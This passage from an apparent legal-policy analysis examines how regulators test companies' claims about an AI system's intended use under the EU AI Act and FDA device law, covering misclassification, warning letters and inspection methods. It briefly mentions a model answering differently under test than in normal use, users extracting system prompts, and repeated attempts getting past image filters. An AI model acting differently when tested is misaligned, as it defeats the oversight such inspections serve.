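These powers do not give authorities a reason to examine one product among thousands, so they will have to rely heavily on complaints. Anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement can complain to the authority under Article 85, and EU whistleblower law protects people who report one. An employee who built a function to rank applications will know that it exists, even if the rejected applicants do not.

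### Article 80 step by step

Where a provider does claim the exemption, Article 80 sets out the following procedure:

1. The authority needs sufficient reason to consider that the system is in fact high-risk. It can use the EU database to choose systems to check.
2. It evaluates the classification against Article 6(3) and the Commission's guidelines. The guidelines do not bind anyone, but at this step the Act requires the authority to use them.
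3. If it finds the system high-risk, it must order the provider to comply with the high-risk duties and take corrective action by a deadline that the authority may set.
4. If customers use the system in other countries too, the authority informs the Commission and the other member states. The provider must correct every affected system it has supplied in the EU.
5. A provider that fails to comply in time faces fines, and the authority must restrict the system or remove it from its national market. If neither the Commission nor another national authority objects within three months, the measure counts as justified.
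6. If the evaluation shows that the provider misclassified the system "in order to circumvent" the high-risk requirements, the provider faces fines even if it then corrects everything.

A provider that made an honest mistake and fixed it by the deadline may still be fined, although the procedure, read alone, seems to spare it. The provider was in breach of the high-risk duties until it fixed the mistake, and Article 99 permits fines for such breaches without requiring intent. Whether the breach was intentional or negligent is one factor in deciding whether to impose a fine and how large it should be, alongside the provider's cooperation, its financial gain and whether it reported the problem itself.

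To prove circumvention, the authority has to show what the provider was trying to achieve, and the product alone is rarely enough. It is better evidence if the provider changed the wording but not the software, for example by renaming "candidate ranking" to "document ordering" shortly before the duties took effect. An internal message comparing the cost of compliance with the cost of a new label would be stronger still, as would sales staff promising a ranking function that the provider denied in its written assessment.

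But a provider may redesign its system to leave the high-risk class. If the CV company removes its match score for that reason, it has done what the Act encourages, even if it only wanted to save money. An assessment written before launch, with reasons that a competent person could have believed, suggests that a wrong classification was an honest mistake.

### Fines and the AI Office

Breaching the provider's duties for a high-risk system can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Giving an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request can bring a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1%. The limit is the higher figure for large companies and the lower one for small, medium-sized and "small mid-cap" companies. If the CV company has a turnover of €4 million, the maximum fines are €120,000 and €40,000. Full compliance might cost such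 a company more than these fines, so the threat of losing access to the market probably matters more.

Article 99(4) sets fines for breaching a list of provisions, which does not expressly include the duties to document and register an exemption. Member states must set their own penalties for infringements outside the list, so the penalty for skipping the assessment may vary from country to country.

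The AI Office has broader powers to impose fines over the systems it supervises. Under the European Union's amendments, it can impose fines at the €15 million or 3% level for a breach of any applicable provision of the Act, even one that Article 99(4) doesn't list. A chatbot company that never wrote its assessment therefore risks more than a small software firm under a national authority might.

The AI Office's investigative powers are also more detailed. It can send a simple request for information, which a company may decline but must not answer falsely, or adopt a decision that requires a reply. During an inspection, its officials can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. If national law requires a court's permission to enter, the AI Office must apply for it. A company that refuses to cooperate can face periodic penalties of up to 5% of its average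 daily income or turnover for each day.

Investigations can also end in a settlement. A chatbot provider could offer to stop promoting its product for recruitment, and the AI Office could make that commitment binding. The Office can reopen the case if the provider breaks the commitment or gave misleading information.

The AI Office's exclusive role has exceptions, including AI in Annex I products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice. Where that role applies, a national authority that suspects a misclassification must send the AI Office a reasoned request. The AI Office must say within four months whether it will use its powers.

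### Gaming or honest doubt

The evidence on why providers misclassify their systems is indirect, because no cases on high-risk classification have been decided. It suggests that providers have genuine doubts about how the rules apply. The European Union reports in recital 2 of the July 2026 amendments that consultations showed a need to clarify how to implement and comply with the Act. It concedes in recital 7 that the old definition of a safety component was too unclear for providers to tell whether their systems qualified, and that it risked making too many systems high-risk. However, some of those consulted may have had an interest in showing that the rules were unclear, and neither recital discusses the four exemption conditions.

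Examples in the European Commission's draft suggest that those conditions also leave room for doubt. The Commission exempts a system that organises incoming CVs in a database that recruiters can search. It calls this a narrow procedural task but cites the provision on preparatory tasks. A few pages earlier, it classifies as high-risk a tool that searches job sites and an agency's own CV database by a recruiter's criteria and produces a shortlist. A recruiter looking for a Java programmer with five years' experience could type the same words into either system and get a list of people. The difference may be that the second tool judges which profiles match, but many search functions do that too, so an honest provider could easily choose the wrong example.

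None of this shows that gaming is rare. Unclear rules give a dishonest provider an excuse, and a provider saves as much from a lighter classification whether or not it believes its own argument. Where the errors occur would be more informative, because honest doubt should produce mistakes in borderline cases, including some by cautious companies that take on high-risk duties they do not have. Gaming should also appear in clear cases, such as a ranking tool with no database entry or with an assessment written after the authority's first letter.

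In the early years, most misclassification will probably come from providers who are unsure which class applies and choose the one that favours them. Circumvention would be hard to prove in such cases, and the authority can have the system corrected without proving it. It therefore makes sense to settle the classification first and investigate motive only where the correct class was clear from the facts or the provider has ignored an order.

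## Establishing the intended use of medical AI

Unlike the authorities under the AI Act, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has disputed companies' claims about what their products are for over several decades, and some of the recent disputes concern AI. Device makers have much the same incentive as a provider claiming an Article 6(3) exemption, because a company that calls its software a fitness aid rather than a diagnostic tool can often sell it without prior FDA review.

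### How intended use decides the review

Most devices that the FDA reviews before sale go through a procedure called a 510(k). The company compares its product with a "predicate", a similar device already lawfully on the market. To clear the product, the FDA must find that it has the same intended use as the predicate and that any technical differences raise no different questions of safety or effectiveness. A product with a new intended use therefore fails the comparison, even if it shares every component with the predicate. The company must then find another predicate or take a harder route. The hardest is premarket approval, which requires the company to show from its own evidence that the device is safe and effective.

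An FDA clearance covers the "indications for use" in the company's application, such as the condition the device addresses and the patients it is for. If the company later advertises the device for a different disease, it may be selling the device for a use the FDA has not reviewed.

Some types of device are exempt from the 510(k) procedure. A company chooses the type it thinks fits, lists its product under it and starts selling. The exemption does not cover a product whose intended use differs from that of other devices of the same type.

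In 2016, Congress excluded software from the definition of a device if it is intended to encourage a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. The FDA also has a policy of not enforcing device requirements for other low-risk wellness products, so their makers do not have to list them with the agency.

Companies that use the exempt or wellness route classify their own products, and the FDA usually discovers errors only after the product is on sale.

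### What counts as evidence

The federal rule on evidence of a device's intended use is 21 CFR 801.4. The FDA amended it in a final rule published on 2 August 2021 (Federal Register, 2021), and some editions still print the older text. The current version contains the words "design or composition" and omits the old last sentence, which required manufacturers that knew of another use to supply labelling for it.

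Because the rule's test is "objective intent", the FDA does not have to find out what anyone at the company privately thought. In two criminal cases, judges told juries to ask what a reasonable person would conclude from all the relevant information.

Claims are the most familiar evidence of intended use, and several companies and trade groups wanted regulators to consider nothing else. The FDA replied that a manufacturer could then escape regulation by leaving out the medical claim or making a false one. It cited the case of a website owner who sold the active ingredients of Viagra and similar drugs "for research only" and was convicted by a jury on every count. The Supreme Court declined to settle the question in 2000 and has not settled it since, though four dissenting justices pointed out that the statute uses the word "intended" and not "claimed". Lower courts have mostly sided with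 the FDA.

The Federal Register also gives examples of how a device's design can be evidence of its intended use. A stent, for instance, might be the wrong size for its stated use but the right size for another. In a real case, the makers of a hospital steriliser were convicted of misbranding partly because their larger model differed from the smaller one in chamber size, chemical mixture, temperature and pressure. The one software example is a function that the company has built into a device but locked. The FDA may not review such a function, but the company needs any necessary authorisation before unlocking it. The date of unlocking therefore matters more to an inspector than the presence of the locked code.

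One commenter asked the FDA not to infer a new intended use from design alone. The FDA answered that it examines all relevant evidence, including design. This leaves open whether design alone could ever be enough.

The circumstances of sale can be just as informative about intended use. In a case about surgeons' gloves, the manufacturer denied that the gloves were for medical procedures. The court noted that the manufacturer's only customer, the US government, bought them solely for medical use, and that the powder on them was a kind used only for surgical gloves.

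The rule protects a manufacturer that merely knows how doctors use its device, but only if the FDA has authorised or exempted that device. The rule also mentions only health care providers. A company with no medical authorisation that knows consumers are using its app to monitor a heart condition therefore cannot rely on it. The rule excludes only conclusions based "solely" on such knowledge, so the knowledge can still count alongside other evidence.

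### Two exercise apps that offered diagnoses

In 2025, the FDA sent warning letters to two companies that had listed AI software as "measuring exercise equipment". This exempt type covers products that help patients with exercise rehabilitation and measure their movements. Warning letters are allegations by the agency, not court findings, but they set out the evidence.

The first, FDA's *Exer Labs, Inc. MARCS-CMS 699218* (2025), followed an inspection in Denver in October 2024. The product, Exer Scan, used AI to analyse movement. The company's website invited customers to "Use Clinical AI to Diagnose and Treat MSK Disorders" (disorders of muscles, bones and joints) and offered to screen patients with Parkinson's disease and cerebral palsy. The FDA considered this a different use from measuring exercise, so the exemption did not apply.

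In August, the FDA sent a similar letter to SeniorLife Technologies (*SeniorLife Technologies, Inc. MARCS-CMS 707021*, 2025). The company's website advertised a five-minute iPad test that would detect early signs of Alzheimer's disease from a person's gaze, and an "agent" that would identify the risk of falls. It said the software could help a caregiver obtain "a quick pre-diagnosis". App store pages carried the FDA's logo and the words "FDA Approved", although the FDA had not approved the software.

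In both letters, the FDA's evidence of intended use comes from the company's website. Investigators had visited both companies, but the FDA used their findings to show poor quality management. For example, SeniorLife had never carried out a quality audit. Its complaint file also contained a request to adapt the test instructions to users' age and "disease conditions", which looks like evidence of a medical purpose. The FDA cited the request only as a badly handled complaint, perhaps because the website already showed that purpose.

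The FDA asked both companies to stop distributing the software for the uses described in its letters and to reply within 15 business days. It did not decide in either letter whether the companies could keep selling a version that only measures exercise. According to Hogan Lovells' *AI Health Law & Policy*, Exer Scan was still listed with the FDA as an exempt device when the law firm wrote about the letter. A hospital that looked up the product could easily have mistaken the company's own classification for the FDA's opinion.

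The FDA objected that RadLogics was promoting its imaging software for uses beyond those covered by its clearance. To find the problem, an inspector had to compare the advertising with the indications for use, because checking only whether RadLogics had a clearance would have found nothing wrong.

### WHOOP and the blood pressure reading

The two exercise apps were easy cases because their makers advertised diagnosis. WHOOP, which makes fitness wristbands, did not advertise its Blood Pressure Insights feature that way. The feature gave users a daily estimate of their blood pressure, and the company maintained that it was wellness software meant to show how blood pressure affects performance and well-being.

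In *WHOOP, Inc. MARCS-CMS 709755* (2025), a letter of 14 July, the FDA rejected the company's description of its product. It argued mainly that blood pressure is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, so a product designed to estimate it is intended for diagnosis regardless of the manual's wording. The FDA added that it had cleared other blood pressure monitors whose labels did not mention those conditions either.

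The FDA then added evidence from the product and its marketing. WHOOP promised "medical-grade health & performance insights" on its website, and the display placed the reading on a green, yellow and orange gauge that indicated a target range. The FDA said that WHOOP's disclaimers could not outweigh the design and that some people were using the feature to monitor their hypertension. It did not state in the letter how many people did this or how it knew.

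In *Blood Pressure Rising*, the lawyers Gonzalez, Petrikovsky and Newberger (2025) called the FDA's approach aggressive and noted that the US health secretary had urged all Americans to use wearables less than a month earlier. The FDA's argument from inherent association would also apply to products it accepts as wellness products, such as heart rate monitors and weight-loss apps, since doctors use pulse rate to find heart problems and weight to diagnose obesity. The FDA's argument about harm was better. Someone with hypertension who gets a falsely low reading may put off treatment, and hypertension often has no symptoms that would reveal the mistake. But that risk is a reason to regulate the product, and is only weak evidence of what WHOOP intended.

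WHOOP refused to disable the feature, as Bloomberg Law's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025) reported in August. The dispute ended on 17 June 2026 with the FDA's closeout letter, *WHOOP, Inc. MARCS-CMS 709755* (2026). WHOOP had changed the product and its labelling, and the FDA had changed its wellness policy. The agency said it did not intend to enforce the device requirements against the modified version, but it did not describe the changes or say that the feature had stopped being a device. The case therefore leaves open whether a court would have accepted the FDA's reading of intended use.

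### What the new wellness policy changed

The policy that helped WHOOP is FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), guidance that the agency issued on 6 January. It accepts that a non-invasive product can estimate blood pressure, oxygen saturation or blood glucose and still be a wellness product, if the company intends the output solely for wellness and meets several conditions. Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) describes this as a departure from the FDA's position of 2025. The two documents differ on most of the points in the WHOOP dispute:

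| Point | Letter to WHOOP, July 2025 | Wellness guidance, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A blood pressure reading | Diagnostic by its nature | Acceptable for wellness use if the company has validated the values |
| Risk | Not low, because a wrong reading can delay treatment | Low, in the example of a wristband that tracks activity and recovery |
| "Medical-grade" claims | Part of the evidence against WHOOP | Take the product outside the policy |
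| Presentation of the reading | Coloured gauge supports a diagnostic purpose | Ranges and trends acceptable, diagnostic thresholds not |
| Disclaimers | Too weak to outweigh the design | Part of an example that the FDA accepts |

Wording matters more under the guidance than it did under the letter. Two wristbands with the same sensor and the same reading can now be regulated differently because one company writes "recovery" and the other "hypertension". But the FDA expects the instructions, advertising and user interface to stay within the stated use, and an alert that recommends medical treatment takes a product outside the policy even if the brochure mentions only sleep. A notification may suggest seeing a health professional if it does not name a disease or call the reading abnormal.

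An inspector can check most of these conditions by buying the product and using it. Validation is harder to check because the FDA doesn't review the company's data before sale. The FDA can ask for the data later, and a company that displays clinical-looking values without any clearly fails the condition. The guidance also keeps the old policy's test of whether the FDA actively regulates products of the same type, a point the agency had used against WHOOP. This test is awkward because the FDA actively regulates blood pressure monitors, and the guidance itself lists them as medical products, yet the wristband in its example passes.

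The new policy does not cover SeniorLife's or Exer Labs' products as the companies advertised them in 2025, because both named diseases and offered to screen for them. The guidance also does not amend 21 CFR 801.4. The FDA has decided not to enforce the law against certain products, and it could reverse that decision without Congress's approval.

### Decision support for doctors

Software that advises doctors has its own way out of device regulation. Under the 2016 statute, it is not a device if it meets four criteria, which two FDA officials, Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, explained in March:

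1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests or patterns from devices that take measurements of the body.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or published clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional with recommendations.
4. It lets that professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

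The third criterion has changed most. Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software that gave a single answer instead of a list of options was a device. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) notes that this wording is no longer in the 2026 version and calls the replacement a bit confusing. Software that gives one specific answer still fails the criterion, but the FDA will not enforce the law against it if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other three criteria.

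In an example from Faruq and Deoras, a program recommends a particular antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. The FDA will not regulate this program unless it also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection, in which case it fails the first criterion. The FDA can also be lenient with a program that predicts a patient's risk of heart trouble, but not if it predicts an event within the next 24 hours, because a doctor who must act quickly has little time to question the prediction.

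Some of these criteria are much easier to check than others. An inspector can see whether a program accepts a scan, but needs a doctor to judge whether only one antibiotic was appropriate, and another doctor might disagree. A company that wants the leniency has a reason to claim that its single answer was the only reasonable one, and it does not have to convince the FDA before it starts selling.

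The exclusion covers only advice to health professionals. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) confirms that software for patients and caregivers stays under the agency's other policies. WHOOP could not have used the exclusion, and neither could SeniorLife for the tests it offered to families. Exer Labs marketed to clinics, but software that diagnoses disorders from camera recordings of a patient's movements would probably fail the first criterion.

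### How often marketing departs from the clearance

Warning letters show how the FDA responds to discrepancies it notices, but not how common discrepancies are, because the agency writes only to companies that have attracted its attention. *Marketing and US Food and Drug Administration Clearance of Artificial Intelligence* (Clark, Kim and Aphinyanaphongs, 2023) provides the best available estimate, based on a comparison of the public summaries of 510(k) clearances with the companies' marketing.

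Researchers started with about 3,500 devices that the FDA had cleared between November 2021 and March 2022. They could retrieve summaries for 1,100 of these and selected 119 with significant software. They then checked whether each company's marketing claimed AI that the clearance summary did not mention.

| Category | Devices | Share | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 96 | 80.7% | The summary and the marketing agreed about AI, or neither mentioned it |
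| Contentious | 8 | 6.7% | The marketing hinted at AI with words such as "smart"; the summary did not mention it |
| Discrepant | 15 | 12.6% | The marketing claimed AI or used terms such as "machine learning"; the summary did not mention AI |

The abstract also gives a figure of 84% for consistent devices, a weighted score that counts each contentious device as half consistent.

The overall rate understates the problem for AI products. In 52 of the 96 consistent cases, neither document mentioned AI, so there was little to contradict. Excluding those cases leaves 67 devices, of which 15 (22%) were discrepant. The researchers also could not see all the marketing, because some companies showed their materials only to buyers who asked for a demonstration. A company might well make bolder claims in a private demonstration than on its website.

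The method could also overstate the rate because the summaries have no fixed format. A company may have told the FDA about its AI in the full application but left it out of the summary. Clark and colleagues do not suggest that the discrepant devices were unsafe.

A more basic limit is that the study compared statements about technology, not about intended use. If a company accurately advertises the AI in its cleared device but promotes it for a disease the FDA didn't clear it for, the study would count the device as consistent. Conversely, it would count a device that does exactly what the FDA cleared it to do as inconsistent if the brochure adds "AI" to help sell it.

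The ultrasound system NovaGuide 2, one of the discrepant devices, shows how the two questions can overlap. Its summary describes a system that measures blood flow in the brain as an addition to standard practice. The researchers called it discrepant because its advertisement mentions "cutting-edge AI", but the advertisement also says that the system identifies brain diseases and helps to guide diagnosis and treatment. The second claim matters more to a regulator interested in intended use. A study that coded all 119 devices for such claims would be more useful to an enforcement agency. The devices predate ChatGPT, and companies now have more reason to mention AI in an advertisement than they did in 2022.

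### The manufacturer's word in EU device law

EU device law relies more heavily on what the manufacturer says. Much like the AI Act, Regulation 2017/745 defines intended purpose by the information the manufacturer supplies. Its list of evidence also includes the label and the clinical evaluation, in which the company assesses the clinical evidence for its device. The list does not include the device's design. Advertising that suggests uses not covered by the conformity assessment is itself a breach of the regulation.

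In *Brain Products* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice held that equipment for investigating a physiological process is a medical device only if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose. BioSemi sold a system that recorded electrical signals from the brain, heart and muscles, and said that it was not for medical use. Brain Products, a competitor, argued that the system was a medical device anyway because it investigated a physiological process. The ruling concerned the directive that preceded the current regulation, but the regulation expressly requires a device to have a "specific medical purpose".

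The FDA's main argument against WHOOP would have been hard to sustain under that ruling. An EU authority would have to show that the company intended the wristband's blood pressure estimates for a medical purpose, not just that the wristband produces them. A website advertising "medical-grade" insights would be useful initial evidence.

The Court looked more closely at function in *Snitem* (2017), which concerned Philips software that helped hospital doctors prescribe drugs. It held that software is a medical device in respect of a function that uses a patient's own data to detect contraindications, drug interactions and excessive doses, even if the software does not act on the body. Software that only stores or transmits patient data is not a device. If a program has several modules, device law covers only those with a medical purpose.

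In *Snitem*, Philips wanted its software to count as a medical device, because the software already carried the EU's CE mark and France was demanding a further national certificate. The case therefore does not prove that function can override a company's denial that its product is a medical device. The judgment helps an authority decide which functions are medical once the manufacturer's purpose is reasonably clear, but it is less useful against a manufacturer that consistently describes the same function as research or fitness.

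In the EU, a company that denies its software has a medical purpose can also avoid the AI Act's high-risk duties for regulated products, although the software could still be high-risk for another reason.

### Chatbots that disclaim medical use

A chatbot may tell a user with chest pain what is probably wrong and which drug to take, even though its terms say it does not give medical advice. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested whether two language models, GPT-4 and Llama-3, could be induced to give the kind of decision support the FDA regulates. Both did so readily in a range of scenarios, though the FDA had authorised neither for that use. Much stronger models have since replaced both.

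The US rule on evidence of intended use, 21 CFR 801.4, gives some support for inferring a medical purpose from such answers. Under the rule, a product's design can be evidence of its intended use, and a chatbot's answers result from design choices about training, instructions and filters. Its provider can make it refuse to name a drug, as providers do with other subjects. If a provider knows that millions of people ask about their symptoms and chooses to let the chatbot diagnose them, a disclaimer of medical use in the terms of service looks much like the "not for human consumption" labels on synthetic drugs, which courts have disregarded. The provider would also lack the protection that the rule gives to makers of authorised devices, because its chatbot has no medical authorisation and most of its users are not health professionals.

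A chatbot, however, answers whatever people ask. Users can get a diagnosis, a sonnet or a tax calculation from it, and it would be odd to say that the provider intends each as a separate product. Medical textbooks also contain device-like advice. If the ability to produce such advice were enough to establish intended use, device law would have the same problem as a capability test under the AI Act, and a small company could hardly offer a general-purpose model without FDA review. How the advice was induced also matters, because an answer that a researcher obtains after several attempts is weaker evidence of the provider's purpose than one that an ordinary user gets straight away.

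Using a chatbot's output as evidence of its intended use may also raise a free speech problem under the Constitution. In 2021, the FDA answered free speech complaints partly by saying that evidence about a product's design will not typically involve speech, according to the Federal Register. That answer fits chatbots less well than stents, because the evidence about a chatbot's design consists largely of the sentences it produces. The objection may still fail, since courts have long allowed speech as evidence of intended use.

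The FDA has not resolved the question. Its 2026 wellness guidance gives no example of a chatbot, although the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* lists wellness chatbots among the products for which the rules had become unclear. The agency's August 2026 discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI lists uncertainty about the bounds of a device's intended use among the risks, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that these products accept open-ended questions and give variable answers, which is one reason for the uncertainty.

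According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026), the FDA's paper proposes ranking each function by how strongly it directs the user towards an action, or takes the action itself, and by how much harm a wrong output could do. An inspector could apply both criteria to a chatbot's answers without asking what anyone intended. But the scheme ranks the risk of medical devices, and whether a general chatbot is a medical device still depends on its intended use.

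Neither a general chatbot's output nor its provider's disclaimer seems enough on its own to settle whether the chatbot is a medical device. Regulators should give more weight to how the provider developed and promoted the chatbot. A provider that hired doctors to improve the chatbot's diagnoses, advertised its scores on medical examinations or added a button for uploading blood test results has made choices that are hard to explain without a medical purpose. If a provider did none of these things and its chatbot directs people with chest pain to emergency services, its disclaimer is believable, even if a determined user can still get a diagnosis.

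## Testing what the system is built to do

A company can revise its brochures more easily than its software. Suppose the CV tool's provider has withdrawn its sales presentation and now says the match score measures how cleanly the software converted each CV. An authority can test that claim on the product itself, but it first needs a legal right to examine it.

### Getting access before the class is settled

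The access powers in Article 74(12) and (13) of the AI Act cover only high-risk systems, even when the dispute is over whether a system is high-risk. Article 74(12), in Osborne Clarke's text, gives authorities full access to a provider's documentation and to its training, validation and testing data. Article 74(13) gives them access to source code as a last resort, if they need it to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements and have exhausted tests based on the provider's data and documents, or found them insufficient. The CV company can answer either request by saying that its tool is not high-risk.

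Article 74(1) offers a way round. It applies Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general market surveillance law, to every AI system within the Act's scope, whatever its class. Article 14(4) of that regulation, which the European Union (2024) publishes in consolidated form, lists the minimum powers that member states must give their authorities. They include powers to:

- require documents, technical specifications, data and information on a product's technical aspects, including access to embedded software where the authority needs it to assess compliance (point (a));
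- carry out unannounced inspections and enter business premises (points (d) and (e));
- acquire samples, if necessary under a cover identity, and reverse-engineer them (point (j)).

The AI Act lets authorities use points (d) and (j) remotely, which suits software that runs on the provider's servers.

Point (a) leaves some room for argument. "Embedded software" suggests a program inside a physical product, although an authority can reply that the AI system is the product and that its settings are technical aspects of it. A provider could also object that a general power must not be used to get around Article 74(13)'s protection of source code. EU legislators accepted a similar objection for the AI Office in Recital 33 of their July 2026 amendments, which bars the Office from relying on a general power to avoid the limits on a related specified one. The recital does not address national authorities,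 but a court might reason the same way about them. An authority would be safer using point (a) for documents and settings, and waiting to seek source code until it has enough evidence to call the system high-risk.

Point (j) avoids the problem because the authority can buy the product covertly without the provider's cooperation and without first deciding which class the system belongs to. If tests on the purchased product reveal a listed use, the authority can request the training data under Article 74(12).

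Authorities must use their general powers proportionately, and a member state may require them to get a court's permission. Before taking a measure against a company, an authority must normally give it at least 10 working days to respond. Member states may let authorities recover their costs, including the cost of tests, but only in cases of non-compliance.

If the CV tool runs on another company's general-purpose model, the provider may know little about how that company trained it. Under Article 75(3), an authority that has tried everything else to get information about the model can ask the AI Office to enforce access. The Office must pass on what it considers relevant within 30 days. Article 75(3) also covers only investigations of a "high-risk AI system", so the provider can raise the same objection. However, a general-purpose model reveals little about what the provider intends to do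 with it. The provider's instructions and settings reveal more, and point (a) covers those, which makes the gap less important.

### Using the product as a customer

The cheapest test is to subscribe to the product and use it as an ordinary employer would, which requires the subscription fee and a few days of an official's time. The official can see the questions on the set-up screens, the examples the provider supplies and what the sales staff recommend. A set-up question such as "How many candidates do you want to interview?" would be hard to reconcile with a declared purpose of converting documents.

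If the official finds a function this way, the provider offers it to at least some customers without special arrangements. The official may still miss functions reserved for larger customers or left out of a trial version. A provider that sells only to businesses may look up new customers in the company register, so a cover identity needs a plausible company behind it.

### A paired-input test on the CV tool

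The subscription shows that a score exists but not what it measures. To find out, the authority can upload pairs of CVs that differ in only one feature.

The authority writes 60 CVs for invented programmers and makes two versions of each. One version lists "Java" and the other lists "Ruby", another programming language with a four-letter name, so the layout stays the same. If the score measures conversion quality, changing the language should not systematically affect it. If it measures suitability, the Java version should usually score higher when the job advertisement specifies Java, and the Ruby version when it specifies Ruby. As a control, the authority makes 60 more pairs that differ only in a hobby, "chess" or "music".

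Suppose the tool gives these results:

| Pairs | Advertisement asks for | First version higher | Second version higher | Equal | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java / Ruby | Java | 41 | 9 | 10 | About 1 in 180,000 |
| Java / Ruby | Ruby | 8 | 40 | 12 | About 1 in 300,000 |
| Chess / music | Java | 14 | 11 | 35 | About 7 in 10 |

The last column comes from a sign test, which ignores tied pairs and counts only which version scored better in each of the others. If the programming language did not affect the score, each remaining pair would be like a coin toss. In the first row, the value is the probability that 50 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 41 to 9, in either direction.

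The first two rows together refute the provider's explanation. A measure of conversion quality should not score Java higher, let alone reverse that ranking when only the advertisement changes. The control shows that the score does not change with just any altered word. The test takes 360 uploads, perhaps a few days' work for someone who can write a short script, and uses no real applicant's data.

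The result proves that the score compares applicants with a job, but not that the provider wants employers to use it to choose applicants. Few other uses for such a score come to mind, though.

A null result would be harder to interpret. Suppose the Java version had scored higher in 27 of 50 unequal pairs. That would fit both the provider's account and a score that slightly favours matching CVs. If the score favoured the matching CV 60% of the time, a test with 50 unequal pairs would miss this about three times in four at the usual 5% significance level. The authority would need roughly 200 unequal pairs for an 80% chance of detecting it. The tool might also score something else, such as years of experience, or only score applicants for customers who have switched the function on. A null result is therefore evidence only about the feature and version that the authority tested.

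Auditors often use paired inputs to look for discrimination, for example by changing a man's name to a woman's. This doesn't show what the system is built to do, because a system that gives both names the same score can still be a high-risk hiring system.

### Looking inside the product

The provider has made many small design choices that an inspector can compare with the declared purpose:

| Where to look | Fits a converter | Fits a selection tool |
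|---|---|---|
| Output fields | Name, employers, dates | Rank, "top candidate", reason for rejection |
| Default settings | CVs in order of upload | Highest score first, low scores hidden |
| System prompt | "Copy each entry into the matching field" | "Identify the strongest applicants" |
| Integrations | Saves files in a document folder | Moves applicants to the "interview" stage in recruitment software |
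| Training labels | Correctly extracted fields | Past invitations to interview |
| Optimisation target | Fewest conversion errors | Closest agreement with recruiters' choices |

A customer can see some output fields and defaults on the screen, and often more in the technical documentation for connecting the tool to other software. Defaults are especially important because many users never change them. An integration shows where the provider expects the output to go next. An engineer can check these items in a few days. What the engineer finds sometimes has an innocent explanation. For example, a provider may have copied a "rank" field from a software library and never used it.

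The system prompt is the standing instruction that a provider gives a language model before the user's text arrives. It can be the best piece of evidence, because the provider has written in plain language what it wants the model to do. Customers cannot normally see it. Some try to make the model repeat it, but the model may invent or alter the text, so the authority should demand the original under point (a), along with its earlier versions. The provider may dispute the demand on trade secret grounds, but reading the prompt takes only minutes.

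Training labels are the answers a model learns from. A model trained on past invitations to interview learns to imitate recruiters, even if its manual describes a different purpose. The optimisation target, which is the quantity that training tries to improve, is also evidence of purpose. So is the test data, because companies normally test a product on the job they want it to do. These records are hard to explain away, but specialists may need weeks to examine them, and the files may contain thousands of real applicants' data. If a start-up has only written a prompt for another company's model, it has no training labels for regulators to inspect.

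Examining a model's weights, the numbers set during training, requires the most access and reveals the least about the system's purpose. An authority with secure computers and expert staff could use the weights to study what the model computes internally, but it would mostly learn what the model can do, which is seldom in dispute. The weights are more useful if the authority suspects that the model answers differently in tests than in normal use.

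### Capability and specialisation

The paired test works on the CV tool because converting CVs doesn't require comparing applicants with jobs. The test would reveal little about the intentions of a general chatbot's provider, because any good general model would give much the same result.

Signs of specialisation are stronger evidence, because they take the provider effort and would be pointless without the particular use. Examples include training a chatbot further on recruiters' decisions and giving it a ready-made connection to recruitment software. A button that says "Compare applicants" takes less work to add but is equally hard to explain by any other use. A larger memory for documents is weaker evidence, because it would help a lawyer or a novelist as well as a recruiter.

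An authority can also measure specialisation by comparing the product with its base model. Suppose the base model agrees with a panel of recruiters on 60% of applicants and the product on 78%, while both summarise contracts equally well. This suggests that someone has improved the product specifically for hiring. The comparison requires access to the version of the base model that the product uses. Finding no difference would again prove little, because a strong base model may already rank CVs well.

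### The rule for intimate images

The AI Act's ban on systems that produce intimate images without consent has applied since 2 December 2026. It covers realistic images, video and audio of identifiable people, as well as child sexual abuse material. Under Article 5(1a), in the European Union's amendments, a provider that declares some other purpose still breaks the law if both of these conditions hold:

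- The system's design, training, capabilities or functions make the material a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without significant technical modification.
- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent this reliably and to correct misuse that the provider observes or others report.

A provider therefore gains nothing by calling its product a photo editor for fashion shops. An inspector can open an ordinary account, make requests a typical user might make and count the results. The test photographs can come from volunteers who consent to their use. If the system edits them without checking for consent, it would presumably edit anyone else's picture too. For child abuse material, according to recital 13, the law should not prevent legitimate tests of a system's compliance.

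The article sets no numerical threshold for "reproducible" or "reliably". If a filter blocks 99 requests in 100, and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one image. Under Recital 12, safeguards are acceptable if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the risk. An inspector therefore has to count the filter's failures and compare it with the best filters in use. The inspector can test whether the provider meets its duty to correct misuse by reporting a failure and seeing what the provider does.

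Companies would gain much less from false declarations if a similar rule covered the sensitive uses in Annex III. The CV tool foreseeably and reproducibly ranks applicants, so the authority would not have to prove what the company intended. But most of the burden would fall on providers of general-purpose tools, as it would under a capability test. A recruiter might ask a chatbot which of two CVs fits an advertisement better, and a job seeker might ask the same question about two drafts of their own CV. A filter cannot reliably tell these users apart, so the provider would have to refuse both or meet the high-risk duties.

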